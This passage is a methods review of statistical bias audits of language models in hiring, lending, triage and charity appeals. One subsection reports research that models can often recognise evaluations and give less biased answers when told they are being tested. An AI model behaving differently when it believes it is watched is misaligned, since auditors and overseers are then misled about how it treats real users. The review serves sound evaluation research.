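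A rerun would have been a much easier baseline to exceed than a paraphrase. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect did not significantly exceed that of the paraphrase. Part of that drop may be due to the paraphrase test being statistically more demanding. The study also had limited room to find flips; on one question, the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 patients. Paraphrasing a medical history can also subtly change its meaning, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect.

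A test of direction on a different task did find bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked which job each person held. They measured the answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which changes with the model's confidence even when its final answer stays the same. Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, far more than chance would explain. A drop of 0.5 turns a probability of 50% into 38%, but 99% into only 98.4%. The models were usually so confident that the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, even in the larger model.

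The paraphrase baseline is limited when it measures only how far answers move, not their direction. For example, a paraphrase might move candidates' scores by ten points, up for half and down for the rest, while a name lowers every score by five. The paraphrase moves the scores more, but only the name puts a group at a disadvantage.

The same limit affects another reanalysis, which covered 70 scenarios about decisions such as whether to approve a request. Describing the person as Black instead of White raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yang and colleagues found that none of the 14 demographic changes they tried changed the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. But their tests did not account for the direction of the changes, so the model could still consistently favor Black people.

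### Why flip rates are weak evidence

Even with a perfect baseline, a flip rate is a poor way to detect a small bias. Let p be the probability that the model accepts a candidate under name A, and q the probability under name B. If the runs are independent, a pair flips when A is accepted and B rejected, or the reverse:

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two runs under name A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs under name B with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two noise floors is

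average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

flip rate − average floor = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

So the flip rate exceeds the floor by the square of the gap, a result that Bellibatlu and colleagues also derive. A gap of 10 percentage points adds one point to the flip rate, and a gap of three points adds less than a tenth of a point.

Suppose a candidate has a 55% chance of acceptance under name A and a 45% chance under name B. Two runs disagree 49.5% of the time when the name stays the same and 50.5% of the time when it changes. A ten-point difference in acceptance, which few people would call trivial, therefore raises the disagreement rate by only one percentage point.

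The number of observations needed to detect each difference follows from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, each arm of the comparison needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the difference to detect and V is the sum of the variances of one observation from each arm. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%.

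| Quantity compared | d | V | Observations per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap: 55% against 45% | 0.10 | 0.495 | about 390 runs |
| Flip rate against floor: 50.5% against 49.5% | 0.01 | 0.500 | about 39,000 pairs |

The flip rate needs a hundred times as many observations because the difference is a tenth as large and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Each observation also takes two runs.

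A flip rate close to the rate at which identical reruns disagree therefore proves neither bias nor fairness. If reruns disagree almost 50% of the time, the model's instability could explain nearly all of a 50% flip rate, but a 10-point gap in outcomes would also produce nearly the same rate.

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on decisions in ten fields, including hiring and lending. They estimated a baseline flip rate of about 5% from 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or one synonym. Changes to names and other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average and no more than 4.7% in any field. Like the developer, they took this as a sign that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective.

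The data cannot support that reading. Each model judged only about 100 demographic pairs, and none changed more than five decisions. An exact McNemar test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% significance level, so no individual model could have shown a significant effect. The shared 5% noise baseline is also doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3% of its decisions across all the swaps in the study, so its own noise level is unlikely to be as high as 5%.

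Auditors must also estimate the noise floor from reruns under both names. Suppose acceptance rises from 80% under name A to 90% under name B. The flip rate is 26%, below name A's own floor of 32%, so an auditor who reran only name A might conclude that the swap had no effect. If acceptance instead rises by the same 10 points from 10% to 20%, the flip rate is again 26%, but name A's floor is now 18%, and the same auditor might conclude that the swap did have an effect.

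Noise from the model's own instability matters little when effects are large. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), rerunning the baselines moved the results by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark, while influences placed in the prompt moved them by 12 to 18. The gaps in recent name audits are usually a few points or less, so the noise matters much more there.

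### What a signed test can still miss

A signed test such as McNemar's avoids the squaring problem, because random flips are equally likely to favour either name. It needs no separate estimate of the floor and works with one run per name on each case. But a peculiarity of one name can look like a group effect, and the test can miss effects that cancel out across cases.

The first problem appeared in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of pain treatment. Young and Matthews described patients in pain, varied their race and sex, and asked models to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and decide on medication. They compared every other group with White men. When names signalled the group, Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men, which looks like a small bias against White men.

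The audit used two White men's names, however, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them. Other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on average, but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. Young and Matthews did not formally test this contrast between the two names, so it might be due to chance, but they could not have noticed it if they had used only Greg Baker.

Opposite effects are harder to spot because they can cancel out. A model that favoured men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs could have an average gap of zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this with 300 cases. When the cue raised the probability of a decision by 10 points in every case, McNemar's test detected the effect 94% of the time. When the cue raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a significant result only 5% of the time, about as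 often as it would if the cue had no effect.

Averaging over models can hide bias in the same way. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures bias in how models refuse requests that would shift power, notes that opposite biases in different models cancel in the mean.

If the auditor can guess where the effects might reverse, the simplest remedy is to choose subgroups in advance, such as engineering and nursing jobs, and test each one separately. Otherwise, each case needs repeated runs under both names. One approach is to split the runs into two independent batches, calculate the gap between the names in each, and multiply the two gaps. Random noise is unrelated between batches, so its contribution to the product averages out to zero over many cases. A real effect has the same sign in both batches, so its contribution is positive whichever name it favours.

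Some auditors report the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, a measure in which opposite effects cannot cancel out. But random variation produces a gap even when the model treats all groups alike. If eight groups have the same true acceptance rate, and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 2.8 points on average. The auditor can estimate the gap expected by chance by shuffling the group labels within each case many times and recalculating the gap each time.

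### Interpreting a result of "no difference"

An audit that compares many groups, tasks and models will find some differences by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value, relaxes the threshold for each larger p-value in turn, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of any false alarm. Another approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

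Every correction makes real effects harder to detect, so an audit that finds no effects after correction may have been too small. Extra calls to the model may not help, since they cannot compensate for testing too few names. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore averages its roughly two billion data points by entity, such as a name, before testing.

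Young and Matthews first ran six patient cases through each model many times and tested the individual responses, so those p-values apply only to these six cases. They later counted each case as a single observation and used a test that randomly reversed the sign of each case's average difference. Six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value was 2/64, or 0.031, even if all six differences had the same sign. After correction for comparing seven groups with White men, no result from this test could have been significant.

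An auditor can reveal such limits by reporting the smallest detectable effect, which at 80% power is about 2.8 times the standard error. In the invented hiring example from the first section, with 1,000 pairs and 60 flips, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points and the smallest detectable effect is about 2.2. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which covers tests on a model's internal representations, recommends fixing the smallest effect of interest before the audit begins. If the audit could not have detected an effect of that size, the auditor should call a null result underpowered.

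To argue that a difference is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, the data support equivalence at the 5% level. In the hiring example, the gap was 2 points, with an interval from about 0.7 to 3.3. The data therefore support equivalence between the two names with a margin of five points, but not three, even though McNemar's test found a significant difference. The auditor should choose and justify the margin before seeing the results, since a generous one can make almost any system pass.

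Planted controls test whether an audit can detect the effects it is meant to detect. Yang and colleagues ran a simple version by swapping a patient's gender and then asking whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer flipped 87% of the time, and their method easily detected the change. This rules out a broken test, but it is little evidence that the method could detect a gap of two points.

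*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) planted disparities of known size in triage rankings of patients. The audit measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.62). It measured one of 0.10 as 0.08 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.22), so it could not distinguish that disparity from zero. The audit reliably detected only disparities of 0.25 or more, which are larger than the effects in dispute.

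None of the 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and triage remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The argument rests mainly on equivalence bounds, which ruled out a penalty of the disputed size in hiring. In lending and triage, the audit could neither detect nor rule out such a penalty.

### A tight null and a loose one

The pain-management audit shows how much the strength of a null result can vary within one study. After their six-case study, Young and Matthews ran a second study in November 2026 that added 50 cases written by a clinician. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for instance with extended reasoning on or off. Of 1,386 comparisons with White men, 25 had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for the false discovery rate across the whole study.

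The comparisons are good evidence that any differences in pain severity ratings were small. On the clinician's cases, all 238 differences were equivalent to zero within half a point on the ten-point scale, and 237 were equivalent within a quarter of a point. A change generally has to be about two points to matter to patients with chronic pain. However, some of this agreement arose because the ratings had little room to vary. One small Llama model gave each of the six original cases a fixed rating regardless of the patient, so its lack of bias on that measure is uninformative.

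The evidence on opioids is much weaker. With six cases, the audit could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. It could therefore have missed a disparity as large as the one in a study of emergency patients that Young and Matthews cite, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

The 50 cases narrowed the range of plausible differences but were inconclusive. Of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid, 229 were equivalent to zero within 10 points, but only 170 were within five. All 238 were equivalent to zero only within a margin of about 16 points. In nine of the 17 configurations that answered these cases, the model offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so it could hardly offer one more often to another group.

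The choice of correction also affected the conclusion. When Young and Matthews corrected only for the seven comparisons within each configuration and outcome, six differences remained significant, all in favour of Black patients. In the largest opioid difference, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered an opioid to Black men 10 points more often than to White men. That result is worth testing on new cases, because a correction across 1,386 comparisons could easily miss a real effect in one model.

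Young and Matthews also gave the two patients in each pair the same seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Sharing a seed can remove noise from a signed comparison, but it also lowers the flip rate. With race and sex stated outright, Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 5.7% of same-seed pairs, compared with 17.9% when an identical prompt was rerun with a new seed. The swap therefore appears to have less effect than rerunning the same prompt. When the swapped pairs also had different seeds, the flip rate was 19.3%, close to the 17.9% from rerunning alone.

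## Posing the question: answer format, wording, realism and recognised tests

An auditor with a good cue and enough reruns still has to decide how to pose the question. The auditor can show the model two applicants one at a time or side by side, after a one-line instruction or a page about the employer, and can ask for a score, a yes or no, a ranking or a sum of money. Each choice can change the size of the measured bias, and sometimes its direction.

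### Rating, deciding, ranking and allocating

Answer formats differ in how strong a preference must be before it shows. If a model slightly prefers one name, a rating from 1 to 5 will usually be the same for both, because the preference is too weak to move the score by a whole point. A yes-or-no decision will change only for candidates near the cut-off. In a ranking without ties, someone has to come first, so even a tiny preference can settle the order. Asking the model to divide a sum of money shows how much more it gives one person, but only if it doesn't default to an equal split.

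*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared three of these formats on the same material. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content, and varied the name on each appeal to signal four racial groups and two genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5 by priority, ranked sets of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in each set. The table compares each minority group with White claimants, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

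| Group | Rated alone | Ranked in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher (0.05 to 0.14) | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.044 places lower (−0.002 to 0.090) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher (0.005 to 0.09) | 0.067 places lower (0.017 to 0.116) |

Lukk concludes that the format can reverse the direction of bias, which might explain why the early hiring audits contradicted one another. But only the result for Asian claimants is a clear reversal. Black claimants lost their advantage in the rankings without falling behind, and the interval for Hispanic claimants includes zero. The effects are also tiny. A gap of 0.067 places would arise if the Asian claimant ranked one place further behind the White claimant in one group out of 15.

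The models always rated appeals one at a time and ranked them in groups, so the reversal could come from the type of answer or from seeing other appeals alongside. Asking models to rate four appeals shown together would separate these two explanations.

Larger reversals appear when the tasks differ more. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. When the models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, they leaned towards women by 0.37, on a scale where 1 means choosing the woman every time. When they wrote free descriptions of people in various occupations, they leaned towards male stereotypes by 0.57. In a version about social class, the models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions.

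That last figure shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one. A forced choice counts even a slight preference as a win, so a model that barely favoured working-class candidates could produce the same result. The test also had only 12 items per attribute, each repeated three times.

One model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused to make any hiring choice that depended on gender. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately. Counting them as unbiased answers would reward a model for not responding, and dropping them would remove a model from the comparison for what may be the right behaviour.

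The tests also ranked the models differently on bias. Agreement between the rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance, although with nine models the analysis could have missed weak agreement. A buyer looking for the least biased model may therefore choose a different one depending on the test.

Changing only the answer format can change how models rank on bias, even when the questions are the same. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, put 360 questions to three small models as multiple choice, as statements to agree or disagree with, and as open questions. Mistral 7B was the most biased in multiple choice and the least biased on open questions. On open questions, the models more often avoided naming either person, which lowers the bias score even if their underlying preference is the same.

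### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Lukk's results come from charity appeals. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They put Lukk's 40 names on 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and sent 40,726 requests to five models. The models rated single profiles, gave yes-or-no decisions on them, or ranked four at a time.

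None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Black applicants received slightly higher ratings than White applicants in hiring (by 0.047 points) and lending (by 0.045), each about half of Lukk's figure. Both intervals excluded zero before correction. In triage the difference was 0.003. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the shortlisting rate was 56% and the gap was 0.2 percentage points.

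The strength of this null result varies by format. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's effects as equivalence margins: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. The hiring ratings passed narrowly, with a bound of 0.084 points. The first set of hiring rankings was too small to establish equivalence, so they added 600 groups of four after seeing the result, which lowered the bound to 0.052 places. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps that the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, well above Lukk's 0.067.

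The planted controls described earlier cannot establish whether effects this small exist. The bound of 0.052, which comes from the most precise ranking test, applies to Black and White applicants, whereas Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black ones. The bound therefore does not rule out the penalty that Lukk reported.

Vohra and Ravikiran, who allowed ties in rankings, suggest that Lukk's ban on ties may have caused part of the reversal. That is possible, but the ban probably does not explain most of it. In their recalculation of Lukk's data, the penalty for Asian claimants was 0.075 places when the appeals had different content and 0.050 when they were identical. Models rarely tie appeals that differ, so the ban should have had less effect on those appeals, yet the penalty was larger for them.

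They also reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. As in Lukk's study, Black claimants received higher ratings, by 0.193 points, and Asian claimants ranked lower, by 0.064 places. Both intervals included zero, so the rerun confirms neither effect.

Together, the studies support a small rating advantage for Black names in some fields. They do not support a general rule that ranking turns an advantage into a penalty, and they leave open whether Asian applicants face a penalty outside charity appeals. Because both studies used the same 40 names, their agreement provides little evidence about other names, let alone other cues. A result from single ratings is not enough to certify the same model for ranking candidates.

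### The wording of the instruction

The instruction can matter even when the format stays the same. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 26 open models on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. In a typical item, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model must answer who was the secretary. The text does not include this information, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones.

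Hida and colleagues wrote ten versions of the prompt, which differed in the instruction and in whether the answer options had capital or small letters. Across these versions, the gender bias score varied by 22 points for one small Gemma model and by less than three for a small Llama model. In the worst case, switching from one version to another reversed which model ranked as more biased in over a quarter of all model pairs. Giving the models four solved examples first made the rankings more stable but did not remove the problem.

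Some of this instability may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts disappears when another model judges the meaning of an answer. Hida and colleagues counted the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, which is one of the rigid methods that *Flaw or Artifact?* criticises. But *Flaw or Artifact?* measured task performance, so its result may not carry over to bias scores.

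Changing a prompt's wording can also change the question. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) used three versions of a prompt, which covered how many people hold a view, how common it is in public discussion, or how far people endorse it. One model's answers on 15 items correlated at 0.18 to 0.47 between versions. Since a view can be widely discussed without being widely held, these low correlations do not necessarily mean the model's answers are unstable.

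Lukk found a similar effect with money. Models gave a median of $165 more to claimants who had lost their income through no fault of their own than to those who had caused their own problem. The gap rose to $280 when the instruction mentioned who would benefit most, and to $381 when it mentioned who was most deserving. An auditor who writes a new instruction for a deployed system may therefore be testing a different policy from the one the system applies.

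An apparent wording effect can also come from a mistake in the design. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring test with two paraphrased instructions, and one seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 standard deviations relative to White ones. This happened because names were assigned to profiles in a repeating pattern, so some profiles received only certain names, and Black names went more often to weaker profiles. Under the original instruction, the profiles given Black names in this test had averaged 2.96 points, and those given White names 3.39.

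When they compared the two groups on the same profiles, the effect of the wording fell from −0.32 to −0.01 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.06). A new run that gave every profile the same mix of names also showed no effect. The original test was balanced, and the error arose only when they selected a smaller sample for the wording check. An auditor should therefore check that each group has the same cases in every subset used for a side analysis.

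### The order of the candidates

When a prompt lists several candidates, their order can affect how the model ranks them. In the rankings by Vohra and Ravikiran, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 places (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The data do not show that position matters more than demographics, because the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

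A candidate's position in the list matters most when it coincides with the demographic cue. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first would create a gap of roughly 0.11 places even if race had no effect on the model, which is more than the 0.067 places that Lukk found for Asian claimants. Auditors can avoid this by rotating the candidates so that every group appears equally often in every position.

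The order of answer options needs the same treatment. Merzlyakova and colleagues found that reordering the options in BBQ changed the measured gender bias and sometimes reversed its direction.

### How much context to include

Many audits give the model only a short instruction and a résumé, but a real employer might add the company's name, a description of its culture and a target for how many people to interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the effect of adding such details. They used real résumés from information technology and changed only the candidates' names. Every prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate.

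With the simple prompt, four open models showed gaps of about two percentage points or less between the interview rates of Black and White candidates. Adding Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page raised the gap to 11 points in one of them, Mistral Small. The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only "yes" or "no". Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

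The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when they had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that last condition, Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Removing Meta's statements about diversity, which they suspected had caused the bias, made little difference.

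Part of such an increase could come from a change in how many candidates the model accepts. Suppose a name always adds 0.4 to the log-odds of an interview. If the model would otherwise accept 95% of candidates, the name raises that to 96.6%, a gap of 1.6 points. If a stricter instruction lowers the acceptance rate to 50%, the same effect produces a gap of 10 points. The gap grows because more candidates are close enough to the cut-off for the name to matter, even though the model is no more sensitive to names. Auditors should report acceptance rates alongside gaps and test at the acceptance rate the employer will use.

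An auditor who read only the written reasoning would have missed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for references to race or gender and also had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. Some of those changes may have been ordinary instability, with nothing to mention, but instability would not produce the 10-to-11-point gap the model showed in that setting.

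Removing the name from a realistic résumé can also leave other cues to race in place. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, signalled Black candidates, while Georgetown and Emory signalled White ones. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

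A college also signals prestige and academic focus, so this gap may not be about race. The gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from White people in a separate dataset. This makes race a likelier explanation, although the pattern could also carry information about things that correlate with race in that dataset.

### Transparent and disguised comparisons

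A side-by-side audit can be transparent or disguised. In a transparent comparison, four people submit the same text under different names. In a disguised one, they submit different texts, and the auditor rotates names and texts across several prompts so that no group gets the better ones. Lukk used the following rotation, in which the numbers stand for four different stories:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
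|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| **Prompt 2** | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| **Prompt 3** | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| **Prompt 4** | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Across the four prompts, each racial group is assigned each story once and appears in each position once. The average difference between groups therefore cannot come from one story being sadder than another, even though no single prompt contains a matched pair.

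The choice had a large effect when Lukk asked models to divide $10,000. In transparent groups that varied race, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised groups, it did so 2% of the time. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent groups and $121, or about 5% of an equal share of $2,500, in disguised ones. The average gender gap was $25 in transparent groups and $102 in disguised ones.

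These figures probably overstate how much extra bias the disguise uncovers. They average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random variation pushes them above zero. If each claimant's share varied by $500 for reasons unrelated to race, even after the rotation, an unbiased model would show a racial gap of about $50 with Lukk's 120 disguised groups per model. Equal splitting removes this random variation along with any bias, so the transparent figure is much less noisy. Comparing the signed gaps, or adding disguised groups in which all the names come from one race, would show how much of the $121 is noise.

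Lukk considers three explanations for why models split the money equally. The models may recognise a bias test and respond accordingly, they may have learned to split equally from similar tests in their training data, or equal treatment may be the right answer when two people have the same need. Lukk notes that models almost never split equally when the appeals differ in the cause of the person's hardship, and takes this as a sign that equal splitting is specific to race and gender.

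The cause of someone's hardship is a relevant difference, however. Vohra and Ravikiran included a better control, in which some groups contained profiles that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied all of these profiles and all those that were identical except for race, but they tied none of the disguised groups. Models evidently tie identical cases whether or not race is involved, at least when the instructions allow ties.

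A transparent ranking in which every candidate ties is therefore little evidence of how the model would treat candidates who differ. Employers seldom receive four identical résumés, so the disguised comparison is also closer to normal use. Transparent pairs remain useful when auditors present each case in a separate session, as in most of the hiring audits described earlier, because the model then cannot compare the cases.

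### Whether a model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed models their earlier requests and asked what each one had been for. The question either listed possible purposes or was open-ended. The table gives the share of groups that the models identified as a test of fairness or bias.

| What the group contained | Chosen from a list | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical profiles, different races | 100% | 89% |
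| Identical profiles, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, same race | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no racial comparison, so the 74% is a false-alarm rate. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option seems to have suggested the answer. An auditor who used only the list would conclude that the disguise had failed, but the open answers suggest it worked.

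Even the high rates in the first two rows do not show that recognition caused the ties. A model that reads four identical profiles has good reason to rank them equally and to suspect a test, so the identical text could explain both. The models also gave their explanations in a separate session after the ranking, so they may have worked out the purpose only when asked about it.

Current models can often tell tests from ordinary use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked a series of questions about their origin. They measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of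 the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Questions that work well for one model can leave another scoring near chance, so Li and colleagues selected a separate set for each. They stress that they measured the ability to recognise tests, and that a model may not consider whether it is in a test unless prompted. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting unprompted remarks about tests gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise them.

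Signs that a prompt is a test can change a model's answers even if the model never identifies it as one. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models a physical attribute, such as a moustache, and measured how likely they were to continue with "he", "she" or "they". When the prompt mentioned gender or contained an explicit instruction, as bias tests usually do, the models favoured "they" more and "he" less. Making gender more prominent in two published benchmarks also changed the bias scores and sometimes reversed them.

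Some of this shift might occur because asking for "a gendered pronoun" is a different request from asking for "a word". Gao and Kreiss say their results can be explained without assuming that models are aware of being tested. Models may have learned from training text that gender-neutral language usually follows questions about gender.

To test whether recognition matters, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the situation while keeping the cases the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values shape their answers, added a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the measured bias and made models mention the evaluation more often. Without the note, most models rarely mentioned being tested, though Kimi and Qwen often did.

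The experiment shows that telling a model about a test can change its answers, so an audit that looks like a test may underestimate bias. It does not show that models had already recognised the test, and if they all had, the note should have had little effect. The note may also have prompted them to be careful. Li and colleagues cite more direct experiments, in which altering models' internal signals of test awareness changed their safety-related behaviour.

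Without such an experiment, an ordinary test score cannot show how far behaviour in use differs from behaviour under test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves a version of this point and recommends limiting any claim about deployment to what the test conditions support. A bias auditor could, for example, claim equal treatment only "in side-by-side comparisons of identical résumés" and test disguised cases before claiming more.

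### Controlled and realistic cases

Using real cases makes a test less artificial, but they do not come in matched pairs. Lukk considered editing real fundraising appeals but decided against it because they vary in length, complexity and urgency, and standardising them would have meant rewriting much of the text. Appeals written by hand for the study gave Lukk control over these features, but they were all in one author's style and lacked the photographs and fundraising targets that real appeals contain.

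Free-text answers are closer to how people use chatbots, but they can be harder to score because a person or another model has to decide what each one means. Merzlyakova and colleagues note that the apparent drop in bias in their open answers may partly reflect errors by the model that classified them.

Some realistic features do not weaken control. An auditor can use an employer's actual instruction, company description and selection rate for every applicant and change only the name. The result then applies to the system that the employer uses. It may not apply to another employer, given how much the gaps changed with the company details in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Even their more realistic prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, which most employers would include.

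Audits can also make the way a model returns its answer more realistic. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated some decisions and rankings with the model submitting its answer through a software function, as it would inside an automated hiring system. In the shortlisting test, where the model still read one prompt and made one decision, the racial gap was 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), so they detected no effect but could not exclude a gap of a few points.

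## Auditing a conversation with several turns and memory

The tests so far all stop after one answer. Chatbot users usually reply, and their reply depends on what the system told them. A name in the first message can therefore affect the tenth answer in two ways. The system may still be reacting to the name, or it may be reacting to a conversation that took a different course because of the name.

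An auditor has to decide whether to let the user's later turns depend on the system's replies. In a replayed conversation, the auditor writes the user's turns in advance and sends the same ones under both cues, which isolates the system's direct response to the cue. In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays the user and responds to whatever the system says. This lets the cue change the user's later turns as well, but it adds the second model's habits and randomness.

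### Direct and total effects

Suppose a customer-service chatbot asks a clarifying question of 30% of users whose names suggest group A and 20% of users whose names suggest group B. Users who get the question solve their problem 80% of the time, because their answer supplies a missing detail. Everyone else succeeds 50% of the time. The success rates are:

Group A: 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 50% = 59%

Group B: 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 50% = 56%

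The name makes a 3-point difference, but replaying a fixed script would not detect it. The auditor wrote the user's turns without knowing that the system would ask a question, so the scripted user continues without answering, and both groups succeed 50% of the time. Scripting the question and its answer for everyone also hides the difference, because both groups then succeed 80% of the time.

Let Y(c, h) be the success rate when the cue is c and the earlier turns are h, and let H(c) be the earlier turns that arise under cue c. The two designs measure different quantities:

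direct effect = Y(A, h) − Y(B, h)

total effect = Y(A, H(A)) − Y(B, H(B))

The replay correctly measures the direct effect as zero. This result is misleading only if an auditor takes it as a measure of how the system treats its users.

An auditor can separate the two effects by crossing them. This means running simulated conversations under each name, stopping before the final answer, and letting the system finish every conversation once under each name. The example would give these success rates:

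| | Earlier turns arose under A | Earlier turns arose under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer given under name A** | 59% | 56% |
| **Final answer given under name B** | 59% | 56% |

The rate depends on the column, not the row, so the whole gap comes from the course of the conversation. Crossing works when the cue is confined to one line of the prompt, as a stored name is, but it fails for dialect, which is present throughout the user's messages.

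An auditor can find the problem even with a replay by recording what the system does at each turn as well as how the conversation ends. The 10-point gap in clarifying questions already appears in the first answer, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 290 first answers per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Detecting the 3-point gap in success takes about 4,250 complete conversations per group. The question adds 30 points to success, so a 10-point gap in asking produces a 3-point gap in success, assuming the question helps both groups equally.

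### What a simulated user adds

Suppose that assumption is false, and real users in group B who get the question succeed only 60% of the time because the system interprets their answers less accurately. Group B's success rate is then 52%, and the true gap is 7 points. An audit using a simulator that answers the same way for everyone would still measure a gap of 3 points.

Real users can differ from simulated ones by more than that. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people complete retail tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. Dialect may not be the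 only cause, because the two groups were made up of different people. But the simulation had no such groups, so it could not have shown any difference between them.

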